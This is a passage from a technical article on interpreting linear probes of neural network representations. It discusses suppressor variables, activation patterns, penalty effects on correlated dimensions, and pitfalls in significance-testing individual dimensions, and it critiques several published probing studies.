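Statisticians call inputs like h₂ suppressor variables. Whether a ranking should include them depends on its purpose. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance: influence on a model's decision and statistical relation to the target. h₂ is important in the first sense, because the probe predicts worse without it. Greedy selection would add it straight after h₁, which is right if the aim is a small set that predicts tense well. h₂ has no importance in the second sense, and deleting it from a network would not remove any information about tense.

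More elaborate importance scores do not necessarily solve the problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that various popular attribution methods systematically assign importance to suppressor variables.

### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose a correction. A probe's weights describe how to combine the dimensions to recover the signal. To find out where the signal is, they reverse the equation and describe each dimension as a multiple of the recovered signal plus a remainder. Write ŝ = w · h for the probe's output. The reversed model is

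h = aŝ + ε

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Cov(h, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Since ŝ is w · h, the left side equals Σw, and therefore

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

The vector a is the activation pattern. Each entry tells how strongly, and in which direction, a dimension varies with the recovered signal. In the first example h₁ has variance 1 + 4 = 5, h₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. The output ŝ is s itself, with variance 1, so

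a = (5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The noise-cancelling dimension drops out. The correction works for the other two examples as well.

| Dimensions | Weights of the exact read-out | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = s + n, h₂ = n | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| h₁ = s, h₂ = s + n | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| h₁ = 2s + n, h₂ = s + n | (1, −1) | (2, 1) |

A least-squares probe has weights Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y), where y is the label. Correcting these weights by multiplying them by Σ leaves Cov(h, y), the covariance of each dimension with the label. For a property with two values, this covariance is proportional to the difference of means, so the corrected weights give the same ranking as Probeless, which doesn't require training a probe. The equivalence is not exact for logistic regression or for probes with penalties.

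In practice, however, the pattern points in very nearly the same direction as the difference of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes on layer outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied hidden states from the models' step-by-step reasoning into runs where the model answers directly, and trained the probes to predict which states would lead to a correct answer. Across 150 probes, the median cosine similarity between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The median similarity between the raw coefficients and the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. Coefficients and patterns can therefore point in very different directions in current language models, not only in invented examples.

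Haufe and colleagues also checked which vector is right in a simulation, where the true answer is known. They generated 64 channels from a weak signal, a strong distractor that partly overlapped with it, and random noise, then trained logistic regressions to detect the signal. The weights of an unpenalised probe had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76, while the corrected patterns reached between 0.96 and 0.99. The probes also consistently gave large weights to a corner of the grid that contained no signal, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the mistake. This was a hard case, because the distractor made up 60% of the data and the signal only 10%. A weaker distractor would distort the weights less.

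Pahde and colleagues inserted a timestamp into photographs of skin lesions and trained a linear classifier to detect it from the activations of an image network. In their example, the units with the largest classifier weights responded to other features of the images, whereas those with the largest entries in the pattern responded to the timestamp. Across all the layers they tested, the classifier's weights were better at separating images with and without the inserted feature, but the pattern was closer to the change in activations that inserting the feature caused.

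Patterns are usually more stable too. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on different subsets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen with raw weights, and 0.99 with patterns. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) split sentiment data in English, Hausa and Yoruba into halves and compared the vectors from each half. Differences of means agreed better than probe coefficients did in all 23 comparisons across four models, and the gap exceeded sampling error in 17.

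A stable pattern can still reflect a property other than the one being probed. Said and colleagues found one layer in which the sentiment vector was highly reproducible, with a similarity of 0.94 between halves, but almost identical to a vector for sentence length. The correction removes dimensions that are unrelated to the label, but it doesn't account for other properties that are correlated with the label.

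Patterns also don't solve the problem of scale. A pattern entry grows with the dimension's scale, just as a difference of means does, so an outlier dimension with a slight correlation to the label can dominate. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents this, but it also lowers the score of a dimension that contains both the signal and a lot of noise. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, each channel's correlation with the label matched the true pattern at 0.87, worse than the covariance did. Researchers have to decide whether "encodes" means that a dimension predicts the property well by itself, which correlation measures, or that it moves far with the property, which covariance measures.

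### Copies and penalties

Collinearity can also leave a probe's coefficients undetermined. If two dimensions are exact copies and a probe needs a total weight of 1 on them, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all give the same predictions and so the same accuracy. Without a penalty, the choice among them is arbitrary, and if the dimensions are near-copies, the coefficients have large standard errors.

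An L2 penalty splits the weight equally among identical copies of a dimension, because an equal split minimizes the sum of squares. If ten copies share a total weight of 1, each gets 0.1. All ten then rank below a weaker, unrelated dimension on the same scale with weight 0.3, even though any one copy could replace the other nine.

With an L1 penalty there is no single solution. Two copies can have weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or any other non-negative pair that adds up to 1, and the penalty is the same. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove both results for linear regression. They report that in practice the L1 method tends to select one member of a highly correlated group more or less arbitrarily. If it selects one of the ten copies, that copy ranks first with a weight of 1, and the other nine get a weight of zero, like dimensions that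 carry no information about the property.

An L1 penalty can also give very different weights to two dimensions that are 99.9% correlated, because of the tiny part in which they differ, which may be mostly noise. Zou and Hastie show that, with two predictors, the gap between the L1 coefficients depends on the angle between the label vector and the difference of the two predictors, not on the size of that difference. In linear regression with more dimensions than examples, an L1 penalty selects at most as many dimensions as there are examples, however many are informative.

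Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net to deal with this. Any amount of L2 penalty makes the solution unique and gives exact copies equal weights. For dimensions that are merely correlated, they prove a bound. If the dimensions are standardised, and i and j have coefficients of the same sign and correlation ρ, then

|wᵢ − wⱼ| / Σ|y| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

where Σ|y| is the sum of the absolute values of the target. With λ₂ = 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the right side is 0.14, so the two weights have to be close. The guarantee weakens as λ₂ shrinks. At 0.00001, the strength that Dalvi and colleagues settled on, the right side would be about 14,000, which rules out nothing. The theorem concerns linear regression and their probe was a logistic regression with a differently scaled loss, so the figure does not carry over directly. But a very small L2 penalty clearly can't do much to keep correlated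 dimensions together.

Even a strong L2 penalty is only a partial remedy. It stops the L1 penalty from discarding copies, but it again splits the weight equally among them, so ten copies at 0.1 each still rank below a lone dimension at 0.3. Reid and Tibshirani (2015), in *Sparse regression and marginal testing using cluster prototypes*, object that methods such as the elastic net also do not show which variables belong together. They propose clustering the variables by correlation first, picking from each cluster the variable most closely related to the target, and fitting the L1 model to these representatives. In the example, the ten copies would form one cluster, and its representative would get the full weight of 1 and rank first. The output would be a list of groups, which is less striking than a list of neurons but closer to what the data can support. However, in their simulations clustering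 let in more noise variables than the ordinary L1 method, because every cluster supplies a representative, even if it contains only noise.

### Rotating the axes

All of this assumes that the coordinates of a representation are the right things to rank. A probe's accuracy is not evidence for this. If every vector h is replaced by Mh, where M is any invertible matrix, the coefficients (M⁻¹)ᵀw give exactly the same predictions for the new vectors as w gave for the old ones.

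For example, suppose tense lies entirely on the first of two dimensions, so that w = (1, 0). If we switch to axes at 45 degrees to the original ones, with coordinates (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2, the coefficients become (0.71, 0.71). The two dimensions now tie in the ranking, although every prediction is unchanged.

BERT's 768 dimensions can be rotated in the same way. One rotation puts all of w on a single coordinate, and a probe restricted to that coordinate loses no accuracy. Another spreads w evenly, so that each coefficient has a magnitude of about 3.6% of w's length. An unpenalised probe that reaches 99.75% accuracy on tense does so under either rotation. That accuracy shows that a direction for tense exists, but not that the direction has anything to do with a particular dimension, such as 12 or 407.

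An L2 penalty does not change this for rotations, because rotating w leaves its sum of squares the same. An L1 penalty does, because it is 1 for (1, 0) but 1.41 for the same vector rotated to (0.71, 0.71), so it favours solutions that lie along the axes. A short list of non-zero coefficients from an L1 probe is therefore partly a result of the penalty. It also doesn't show that the signal is confined to those dimensions, since, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a probe with few non-zero weights can detect a signal that is present in many channels.

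### Why some axes may be special

For feedforward units, the choice of axes affects the network's computation, even if it does not affect the probe. The nonlinear function inside the block acts on each unit separately, so it gives different results in a rotated basis. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and so turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees as above gives (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The units are therefore real parts of the computation, but this does not show that they line up with properties that people have names for.

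The case is weaker for the coordinates of a layer's output vector. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that rotating these coordinates, and the weight matrices to match, would in principle give a model that computes the same function. If these axes matter, it is mainly because of how training treats them.

There is good evidence that training favours some axes. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, scales each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradients, so the choice of coordinates affects the result. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tests this on a small problem, fitting a matrix as a product of two factors. Starting Adam from the same point in a rotated basis changed the fitted matrix by about a third of its size, while plain gradient descent gave the same matrix to within rounding error.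 *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) finds that Adam also trains less well when the parameter space is randomly rotated. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traces outlier dimensions to optimisers like Adam, and a version of Adam that does its scaling in a rotated basis almost eliminated them.

This shows that some coordinates of trained transformers are unusual, most clearly the outlier dimensions, but not that they represent properties such as tense or truthfulness. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* makes this point about earlier work, which found favoured axes without establishing what kind of direction they select.

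### More features than dimensions

The idea of superposition is a reason to expect that most properties have no axis of their own. If a network represents each feature as a direction and has more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles. In BERT, at most 768 of them can lie along the 768 axes, and the rest have to share dimensions. Pahde and colleagues start from this assumption and treat concepts as combinations of units.

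When features share dimensions, a probe also has to cancel noise. Suppose one feature points along (1, 0) and another, independent of it, along (0.6, 0.8). To read the first without interference from the second, a probe needs weights of 1 and −0.75. The first feature has no component along the second dimension, yet that dimension's coefficient is three quarters as large as the first dimension's. The pattern is again (1, 0). In a network with many overlapping features, a probe for one feature may have weights on many dimensions only to subtract the other features.

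Even with superposition, a network could represent a few important features in their own units and the rest in shared units, which would fit the mixture of single-meaning and shared units in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. The mathematics does not determine which features get their own units, so each property needs its own evidence.

### Comparing with random axes

One way to get such evidence is a random-rotation baseline. The researcher standardises the representations, multiplies them by a random rotation matrix, ranks the new coordinates with the same method, and measures the accuracy of the top-n set. Repeating this many times shows how well n coordinates do when the axes have no special status. If the network's own axes do clearly better, they are probably aligned with the property to some extent. If not, the top-n result is evidence about the direction but not about the units. Without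 standardisation, the comparison would confound alignment with scale, because a rotation spreads outlier dimensions over all coordinates.

The baseline is necessary because some coefficient always ranks first. In a random basis, the largest of 768 coefficients is typically more than three times the average size (the root mean square) by chance. Karwa and Singh found that eleven of BERT's dimensions gave 95% of the full accuracy on tense, but this would be evidence about those axes only if eleven coordinates of a rotated BERT did worse.

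The baseline can sometimes be calculated without an experiment. The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector roughly follow a bell curve, so in a vector with 300 coordinates, about 72 hold half of the total absolute weight and about 151 hold 80%. Ljubešić, Fišer and Peti-Stantić (2018), in *Predicting Concreteness and Imageability of Words Within and Across Languages*, trained linear models to predict from 300-dimensional fastText vectors how concrete a word is and how easily people can picture it. The 80 largest coefficients held 50% of the total absolute weight, and the 150 largest held 80%. The researchers concluded that a significant number of dimensions encode both properties, but these figures are close to what a single direction would produce if it had no relation to the axes.

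By the same calculation, a random direction should have a quarter of its weight in about a tenth of the dimensions. Dalvi and colleagues needed only a couple of dimensions to reach a quarter of the weight for months of the year, which is far more concentrated. The L1 part of their penalty may cause some of this concentration, and rerunning the same penalised probe on rotated vectors would show how much.

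## What significance tests on single dimensions show

Some dimension always ranks first, so many studies compute a p-value for each dimension to separate real associations from chance. Studies of hidden units use two quite different null hypotheses to compute these p-values.

### One dimension alone, or given all the others

The simpler test looks at one dimension and ignores the rest. For tense, the null hypothesis is that dimension j has the same distribution for past and present verbs:

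H₀: p(h_j | past) = p(h_j | present)

Most tests detect only some kinds of difference. A t-test compares means, for example, so it will usually miss a dimension that varies far more for past verbs but has the same average.

The other test concerns the dimension's coefficient in a probe that includes every dimension:

H₀: w_j = 0, with the other 767 dimensions in the probe

If this is true, dimension j adds nothing to the probe's prediction once the other dimensions are known. Either null hypothesis can be true while the other is false, as the earlier examples with a tense signal s and unrelated noise n show.

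| Dimensions | Is h₂ unrelated to tense on its own? | Is the coefficient of h₂ zero? |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = s + n, h₂ = n | Yes | No |
| h₁ = s, h₂ = s + n | No | Yes |

If "encodes tense" means that a probe can predict tense from the dimension, the relevant test is of that dimension alone. The coefficient test shows whether the dimension improves the probe's predictions when the other dimensions are included. When a network's dimensions carry a lot of overlapping information, a probe can be highly accurate even though almost none of its coefficients are significant.

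### Weak associations and false positives

A p-value depends on both the strength of an association and the amount of data. Suppose a dimension has a correlation of 0.02 with tense over 20,000 independent tokens. The test statistic is about 0.02 × √20,000 = 2.83, which gives p ≈ 0.005. But the dimension explains only 0.02² = 0.04% of the variance, and with balanced labels it would classify about 50.8% of verbs correctly. Over 2,000 tokens, the same correlation would give p ≈ 0.37.

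With small datasets, by contrast, significance tests can miss real correlations. With 300 tokens and a strict correction for testing 768 dimensions, a test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 70% of the time. A dimension without a significant result may therefore still carry information about the property.

Testing many dimensions also produces significant results by chance. If none of BERT's 768 dimensions is related to a property, testing each at the 0.05 level will still yield about 38 significant dimensions (768 × 0.05). The smallest p-value will typically be around 0.001, which would look convincing if only that dimension had been tested. Testing all 348,160 feedforward units of Gemma 3 4B in the same way would yield about 17,000 false positives if none were related to the property.

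Most tests also assume independent observations, and tokens from one sentence are not independent. Say the property is whether an answer is false, so that all of an answer's tokens share one label. If each answer has 20 tokens and a dimension's values within an answer have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

The 20,000 tokens then provide only as much information as about 4,200 independent ones, and the p-value in the first example rises from 0.005 to 0.20. Repeated words have a similar effect, because a thousand occurrences of "was" provide much less evidence about past tense than a thousand different verbs.

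Choosing a dimension and testing it on the same data makes the p-value too small. If a researcher picks the best of 768 dimensions unrelated to the property and tests only that one, the result will almost certainly be significant at the 0.05 level. On new data, it would be significant 5% of the time.

### Testing coefficients in a large probe

Collinearity inflates the standard errors of coefficients. For two dimensions with a correlation of 0.98, the factor is 1/√(1 − 0.98²), or about 5. Suppose a linear regression on 1,000 examples, with standardised dimensions and a noise variance of 1, estimates a coefficient of 0.1 for each of the two. If the dimensions were uncorrelated, each standard error would be 0.032 and both coefficients would be clearly significant. With the correlation, each standard error is 0.16 and each p-value is about 0.53, yet a joint test of the two coefficients gives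 a p-value below one in a hundred million. A researcher who deleted every dimension with an insignificant coefficient would delete both and lose all the information they share.

Even without collinearity, the usual tests fail when a probe has many dimensions relative to its examples. Standard software computes p-values for logistic regression from a theory that assumes far more examples than dimensions, and a common rule of thumb is five or ten times as many. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, show that this is not enough. They simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent Gaussian features and tested one of the 400 features that had no effect. A probe on BERT's 768 dimensions with 4,000 verbs has a similar ratio of examples to dimensions. The last two columns apply Sur and Candès's error rates to 768 dimensions with true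 coefficients of zero.

| Significance level | Actual rate of false positives | Expected among 768 | Actual among 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.77% | 38 | 83 |
| 1% | 3.34% | 8 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 0.627% | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.136% | 0.08 | 1.0 |

The relative error is largest for the smallest p-values, which matter most when a researcher tests hundreds of dimensions. The error arises because the estimates vary more than the theory predicts. In the simulation, the coefficient of an irrelevant feature had a standard deviation of 4.75, while the classical formula gives 2.66. The probe also exaggerates real effects. In another of their simulations, with the same numbers of examples and features, the fitted coefficients were about 1.5 times the true ones. The extra noise changes the ranking of dimensions, although scaling every coefficient by the same factor does not.

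Sur and Candès also derive a correction that depends only on the overall strength of the signal, which can be estimated from the data. The correction assumes that features are independent, but BERT's dimensions are not. As *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out, it also requires the coefficients to have finite estimates. Often they don't. If a linear boundary classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its coefficients always improves the fit, because it moves the predicted probabilities closer to the correct labels. The coefficients then have no finite best estimates to test.

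Such perfect separation can happen by chance. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives when to expect it for Gaussian features and large samples. If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the features, separation almost always occurs when there are fewer than twice as many examples as features, which is fewer than 1,536 examples for 768 dimensions. If 90% of the examples have the same label, this boundary rises to about 3,000 examples. It is higher still if the labels depend on the features. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves that there is a similar sharp boundary for a broader family of feature distributions and for other models with two outcomes.

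Karwa and Singh's tense data have only 2,000 sentences for 768 dimensions, and tense can be predicted with 99.75% accuracy, so the classes are almost certainly separable. An unpenalised probe fitted to these data would have no finite coefficients.

A penalty keeps the coefficients finite, but it also pulls them towards zero, so the classical standard errors don't apply. Selecting dimensions with an L1 penalty and then computing ordinary p-values for them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all 768 dimensions are uncorrelated noise and the penalty keeps ten. These will be the ten whose chance correlations with the label are strongest. The ten smallest of 768 p-values run from about 0.001 to 0.013 on average, so all ten would typically appear significant in a refitted probe.

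### Corrections and their assumptions

The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 768 dimensions, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.000065. This keeps the probability of even one false positive below 5%, no matter how the tests depend on each other, but it misses many real associations.

False-discovery control is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the dimensions declared significant. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/768, and declares the k dimensions with the smallest p-values significant. If k is 100, the cut-off is 0.0065, a hundred times higher than Bonferroni's, and about five of the hundred may be false positives. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent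 or positively dependent in a certain sense. A version that allows any kind of dependence divides the cut-offs by about 7.2 for 768 tests.

Both methods need valid p-values. With 20,000 tokens, a correlation of 0.03 remains significant even after Bonferroni correction, although it explains less than 0.1% of the variance. If the tokens are not independent, the correlation may be due to chance.

In a permutation test, the researcher builds a null distribution by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the statistic each time, then counts how often the shuffled data do at least as well as the real data. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 768 dimensions at the 0.05 level takes at least 15,359 shuffles. The researcher needs fewer shuffles if they record only the strongest association among all dimensions in each shuffle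 and compare the real associations with those maxima. This method also accounts for correlations between dimensions.

A permutation test assumes that every reassignment of the labels is equally likely under the null hypothesis. If all the tokens in an answer share a label, the researcher therefore has to shuffle labels between whole answers. Shuffling also breaks the label's link to all dimensions at once, so it doesn't test one dimension's coefficient while leaving the others informative.

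Held-out testing avoids selection bias by choosing dimensions on one part of the data and testing them on another. It also reduces the number of tests, since a researcher who selects ten dimensions only has to correct for ten tests. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, note that splitting requires independent, identically distributed data and lowers the power to detect real effects. For instance, halving the data reduces an expected test statistic of 4 to 2.8. Probing studies can often accept the lower power, because researchers can usually generate more labelled sentences. But they have to keep all tokens of a sentence, and both sentences of a matched pair, on the same side of the split.

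Selective inference uses all the data both to select dimensions and to test them, and corrects the p-value for the selection. Suppose a researcher keeps only dimensions with a test statistic above 2 in absolute value, and one of them has a statistic of 2.5. Its ordinary p-value is 0.0124, the probability that an unrelated dimension would have a statistic at least that large in absolute value. An unrelated dimension would pass the selection with probability 0.0455, so the corrected p-value is 0.0124/0.0455 = 0.27.

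With methods such as L1 selection, it is much harder to work out which datasets would have led to the same choice. Shiraishi and colleagues reduce the problem to a search along a single line through the space of possible datasets. They calculate upper and lower bounds on the p-value during the search, and can stop once the bounds show whether the result is significant. Their method assumes normally distributed data with a known covariance, or one estimated from independent data. A label with two values, such as tense, does not meet this assumption.

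Stability selection repeats the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps the dimensions that are chosen most often. If each run picks q of p dimensions on average and the researcher keeps those picked in more than a share π of the runs, the expected number of false positives is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With q = 20, p = 768 and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.65. It assumes that all irrelevant dimensions are equally likely to be picked and that the selection does no worse than guessing. If two dimensions are near-copies and an L1 penalty picks one of them at random in each run, each appears in about half the runs and neither reaches the 90% threshold.

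Knockoffs test whether a dimension adds information about the property given all the others. For each dimension, the researcher creates an artificial one, its knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other dimensions but is made without using the labels. A dimension counts as a discovery only if its importance score is clearly higher than its knockoff's, and the method limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. The usual version requires knowing the joint distribution of the dimensions, which would have to be estimated for BERT. Collinearity is again a problem. If two dimensions have a correlation of 0.98 and are treated equally, each must have a correlation of at least 0.96 with its knockoff, so its score can rarely be clearly higher.

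### P-values as importance scores

Karwa and Singh use p-values to rank dimensions, without deciding which ones are significant. For each dimension they run a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 1,000 sentence pairs. This test ranks the differences within pairs by size and compares the positive with the negative ones. Its null hypothesis is that the median difference is zero, so it tests each dimension alone. The importance score of a dimension is

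0.6 × (−log p) + 0.2 × M + 0.2 × R

M is the mutual information between the dimension and the label. To compute R, Karwa and Singh fit a logistic regression and repeatedly drop the least important dimensions until 20 remain. R is the absolute value of the dimension's coefficient if it is among those 20, and zero otherwise. They rescale each of the three parts to range from 0 to 1 before adding them.

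They don't correct for multiple tests, arguing that they never accept or reject a hypothesis. This is reasonable for a ranking, because multiplying every p-value by 768 would add the same constant to every logarithm, and the rescaling would then remove it.

The rescaling causes more trouble, because it is evidently done separately for each property. The dimension with the smallest p-value always gets the full Wilcoxon part of the score, whether that p-value is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or about 0.001, the smallest one would expect among 768 dimensions unrelated to the property. For synonyms, Karwa and Singh report that no dimension differed significantly between sentences such as "The music was calming" and "The music was soothing", yet the top dimension scored 0.8751. The other two parts contribute at most 0.4, so more than half of this score came from the Wilcoxon test. The best score for intensifiers ("easy"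 against "surprisingly easy") was hardly higher, at 0.8911, although a probe on all dimensions was 99.25% accurate for intensifiers and only 74% for synonyms.

The maximum score for the control pairs of unrelated sentences was much lower, at 0.3683, which Karwa and Singh present as expected. But all 768 dimensions had the same Wilcoxon p-value for these pairs, so that part of the score could not affect their ranking. If that part was zero for all of them, the highest possible score was 0.4, and the top control dimension reached 92% of it. The identical p-values are strange, since different dimensions of real data should give different ones. A Bonferroni correction that capped every p-value at 1 would explain them, but the paper reports no such correction. If the p-values had varied as they normally do under a null hypothesis, the top control score would probably have been far higher.

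The scores can therefore be compared within a property but not between properties. Dimension 180 scored 1.0 for definiteness ("the bird" versus "a bird"), which means only that it came first on all three measures. The probe needed 25 dimensions to reach 95% of its full accuracy for definiteness, but only four for factuality, where the top score was lower, at 0.974.

A paired test can also give tiny p-values to dimensions that predict poorly. For example, if a dimension rises by 0.1 standard deviations on average from the first sentence of a pair to the second, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 1,000 pairs would give a p-value far below 10⁻³⁰. But a probe given one sentence at a time would be only about 52% accurate with this dimension, because the variation between topics is much larger than the shift.

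Karwa and Singh do not say whether they ranked the dimensions on training sentences only. If the ranking also used the test sentences, the accuracy of the top dimensions is somewhat too high. They also use test accuracy to decide when to stop adding dimensions, which makes the number needed look slightly smaller than it is. Neither problem is likely to matter much for tense, where the differences are large and consistent. For synonyms the associations are weak, so chance affects the ranking more.

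### Strict correction in two studies

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, correct for every test. They studied TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, on emergency-department records. They looked for units that respond to a single diagnosis code among 2,304 layer-output dimensions, 192 from each of twelve layers. They used two measures. A unit's surprisal for a code is −log of the share of units that have at least as much mutual information with that code as it does. Its selectivity is its surprisal for that code divided by its total surprisal over all codes. This is different from the selectivity of a probe, which is calculated using the probe's accuracy on random labels.

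The null hypothesis is that no unit is preferentially associated with any code, and no code with any unit. With N units and C codes, the corrected p-value is

p = 2NC × min(share of units at least as informative, (1 − selectivity)^(C−1))

with a maximum of 1. The factor 2NC covers two measures for every pair of unit and code, so it accounts for the search. Knauer and Rodner report the best pair for each of four prediction tasks.

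| Task | Type of diagnosis | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital conditions | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four units are significant, and only because of their selectivity. Surprisal can't make a unit significant, because the share of units at least as informative is never below 1/N, and multiplying 1/N by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. The unit for critical outcomes has the highest possible surprisal and still gets p = 1.00. Surprisal alone would be weak evidence anyway, since every code has a top-ranked unit even if all the associations are noise.

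The two significant results also depend on the assumption that scores are independent across units and codes, but units in successive layers are related and diagnosis codes form a hierarchy. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge this, and note that their tests do not account for codes with little data. They conclude that some units respond moderately selectively to one type of diagnosis, but none responds almost exclusively to one.

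Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if the observations are not independent. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B steer an agent towards a goal on a 5 × 5 grid and described the grid in six text formats. Each format had 50 trials of three to ten moves. Martorell then tested whether each dimension of each layer's output predicted that a move would bring the agent closer to the goal. The model has 32 layers with 4,096 dimensions each, so the Bonferroni threshold was about 0.0000004.

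Even so, 59.7% of all dimensions, or roughly 78,000, were significant when the grid was described in JSON, which lists coordinates explicitly. That is far too many to be specialised for navigation, and Martorell suspects that most of them merely reflect the input text. The design makes this likely because every prompt contains the whole conversation so far, so successive moves in a trial share most of their text. Failed trials also run to the ten-move limit while successful ones end early, so a dimension that tracks conversation length could pass the test. If a format had 300 moves and each counted as an independent observation, a correlation of 0.29 would be significant, but the threshold would be about 0.65 if only the 50 trials were independent.

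Martorell's main result uses a stricter criterion and counts only dimensions that are significant in all six formats. This leaves 286 dimensions, compared with 12 when he shuffled the dimensions' positions within each layer. The six sets therefore overlap more than randomly placed sets of the same sizes would, but the shared dimensions could still track something else that all formats have in common, such as conversation length. Silencing the 286 dimensions lowered the success rate only from 59% to 55%. With 100 trials per condition, the margin of error on this difference is about 14 percentage points, so the experiment can't exclude a moderate effect.

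The same paper uses permutation tests to check whether whole layers predict the state of the grid, and reports p < 0.001 from ten shuffles. With ten shuffles, the smallest p-value that counting can give is 1/11, or about 0.09. A smaller value requires an assumption about the shape of the null distribution.

### Testing the sign of a coefficient

Researchers can also avoid classical standard errors by resampling. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that decodes recordings from the visual cortex of mice. They added a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a longer list in which only a few units are active. They then tested which of 192 autoencoder units predict the genetic type of the recorded brain cells. These units are neither coordinates of the transformer's own vectors nor feedforward units.

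One procedure resamples the original dataset many times with replacement and trains a logistic regression on each sample. For each unit, the p-value is the share of these regressions in which the unit's coefficient has the opposite sign to its average. A unit is significant if its coefficient almost always has the same sign.

Freeman and colleagues call this p-value two-sided, but it counts only one tail. If the estimates follow a bell curve and the true coefficient is zero, the sign is stable enough to give p < 0.05 whenever the estimate is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero in either direction, which happens 10% of the time. About 19 units would therefore pass if all 192 true coefficients were zero. The paper's appendix gives this threshold of 0.05, but the main text gives 0.01, at which about four would pass. The paper doesn't mention a correction for multiple tests.

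The resampling also treats every time point as independent. Samples from one recording session resemble each other, so Freeman and colleagues kept each session together when they measured the probe's accuracy, but the resampling draws single data points. This makes the coefficients look more stable than they would be across new sessions. Drawing whole sessions with replacement would be a better test.

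The paper is also unclear about which null hypothesis it tests. The main text describes a separate regression on each unit, which would test that unit alone, but the appendix describes one regression on all units, which tests each coefficient given the others. The selected units do carry information as a group, since deleting those associated with one cell type lowered the accuracy of decoding that type from 0.73 to 0.56 and didn't affect the decoding of another type. However, this doesn't show that each selected unit passed a valid test.

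### Calibrating a test on noise

Because so many errors are possible, the safest check is to run the entire procedure on data where the null hypothesis is true. Hai and Li (2026) did this in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* for probes that detect demographic information, such as gender or religion, in language models. They test a whole probe, not single dimensions. Their statistic is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random example of one group above a random example of the other. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5.

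Each probe is evaluated with cross-validation, a common method that trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and rotates until every example has been tested. This is repeated with five random splits. To measure the significance test's actual false positive rate, the model's representations were replaced with pure noise and the same procedure was run hundreds of times. A correct test at the 5% level should give a significant result in 5% of these runs.

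Treating the five splits as independent experiments gave false positives in 22% to 32% of runs across eleven valid settings. The splits reuse the same examples, so they add much less information than five new datasets would. Averaging the splits and using the standard formula for a single test set lowered the rate to between 7% and 11%. The rate was still too high because the probes in a cross-validation share training data, which makes their errors related. The AUC varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the formula predicts. Hai and Li therefore multiplied the formula's standard deviation by 1.4, which lowered the false positive rate to between 2% and 4%.

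Across six real models and varying numbers of sentences that mentioned a demographic group, the calibrated test found a signal in 162 of 216 cases. Of these, 159 remained significant after false-discovery control and 109 after Bonferroni's correction. However, in a setting where the data contained duplicated examples, even the calibrated test had a false-positive rate of 12%.

The factor of 1.4 applies to their procedure and would not carry over to a test of single dimensions, but the method would. A researcher could shuffle the labels between whole sentences or sessions, repeat every step from choosing the penalty to computing the p-values, and count how many dimensions come out as significant. Doing the same for Karwa and Singh's score would show how high the top dimension scores by chance.

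## Testing a ranking by how well its top dimensions predict

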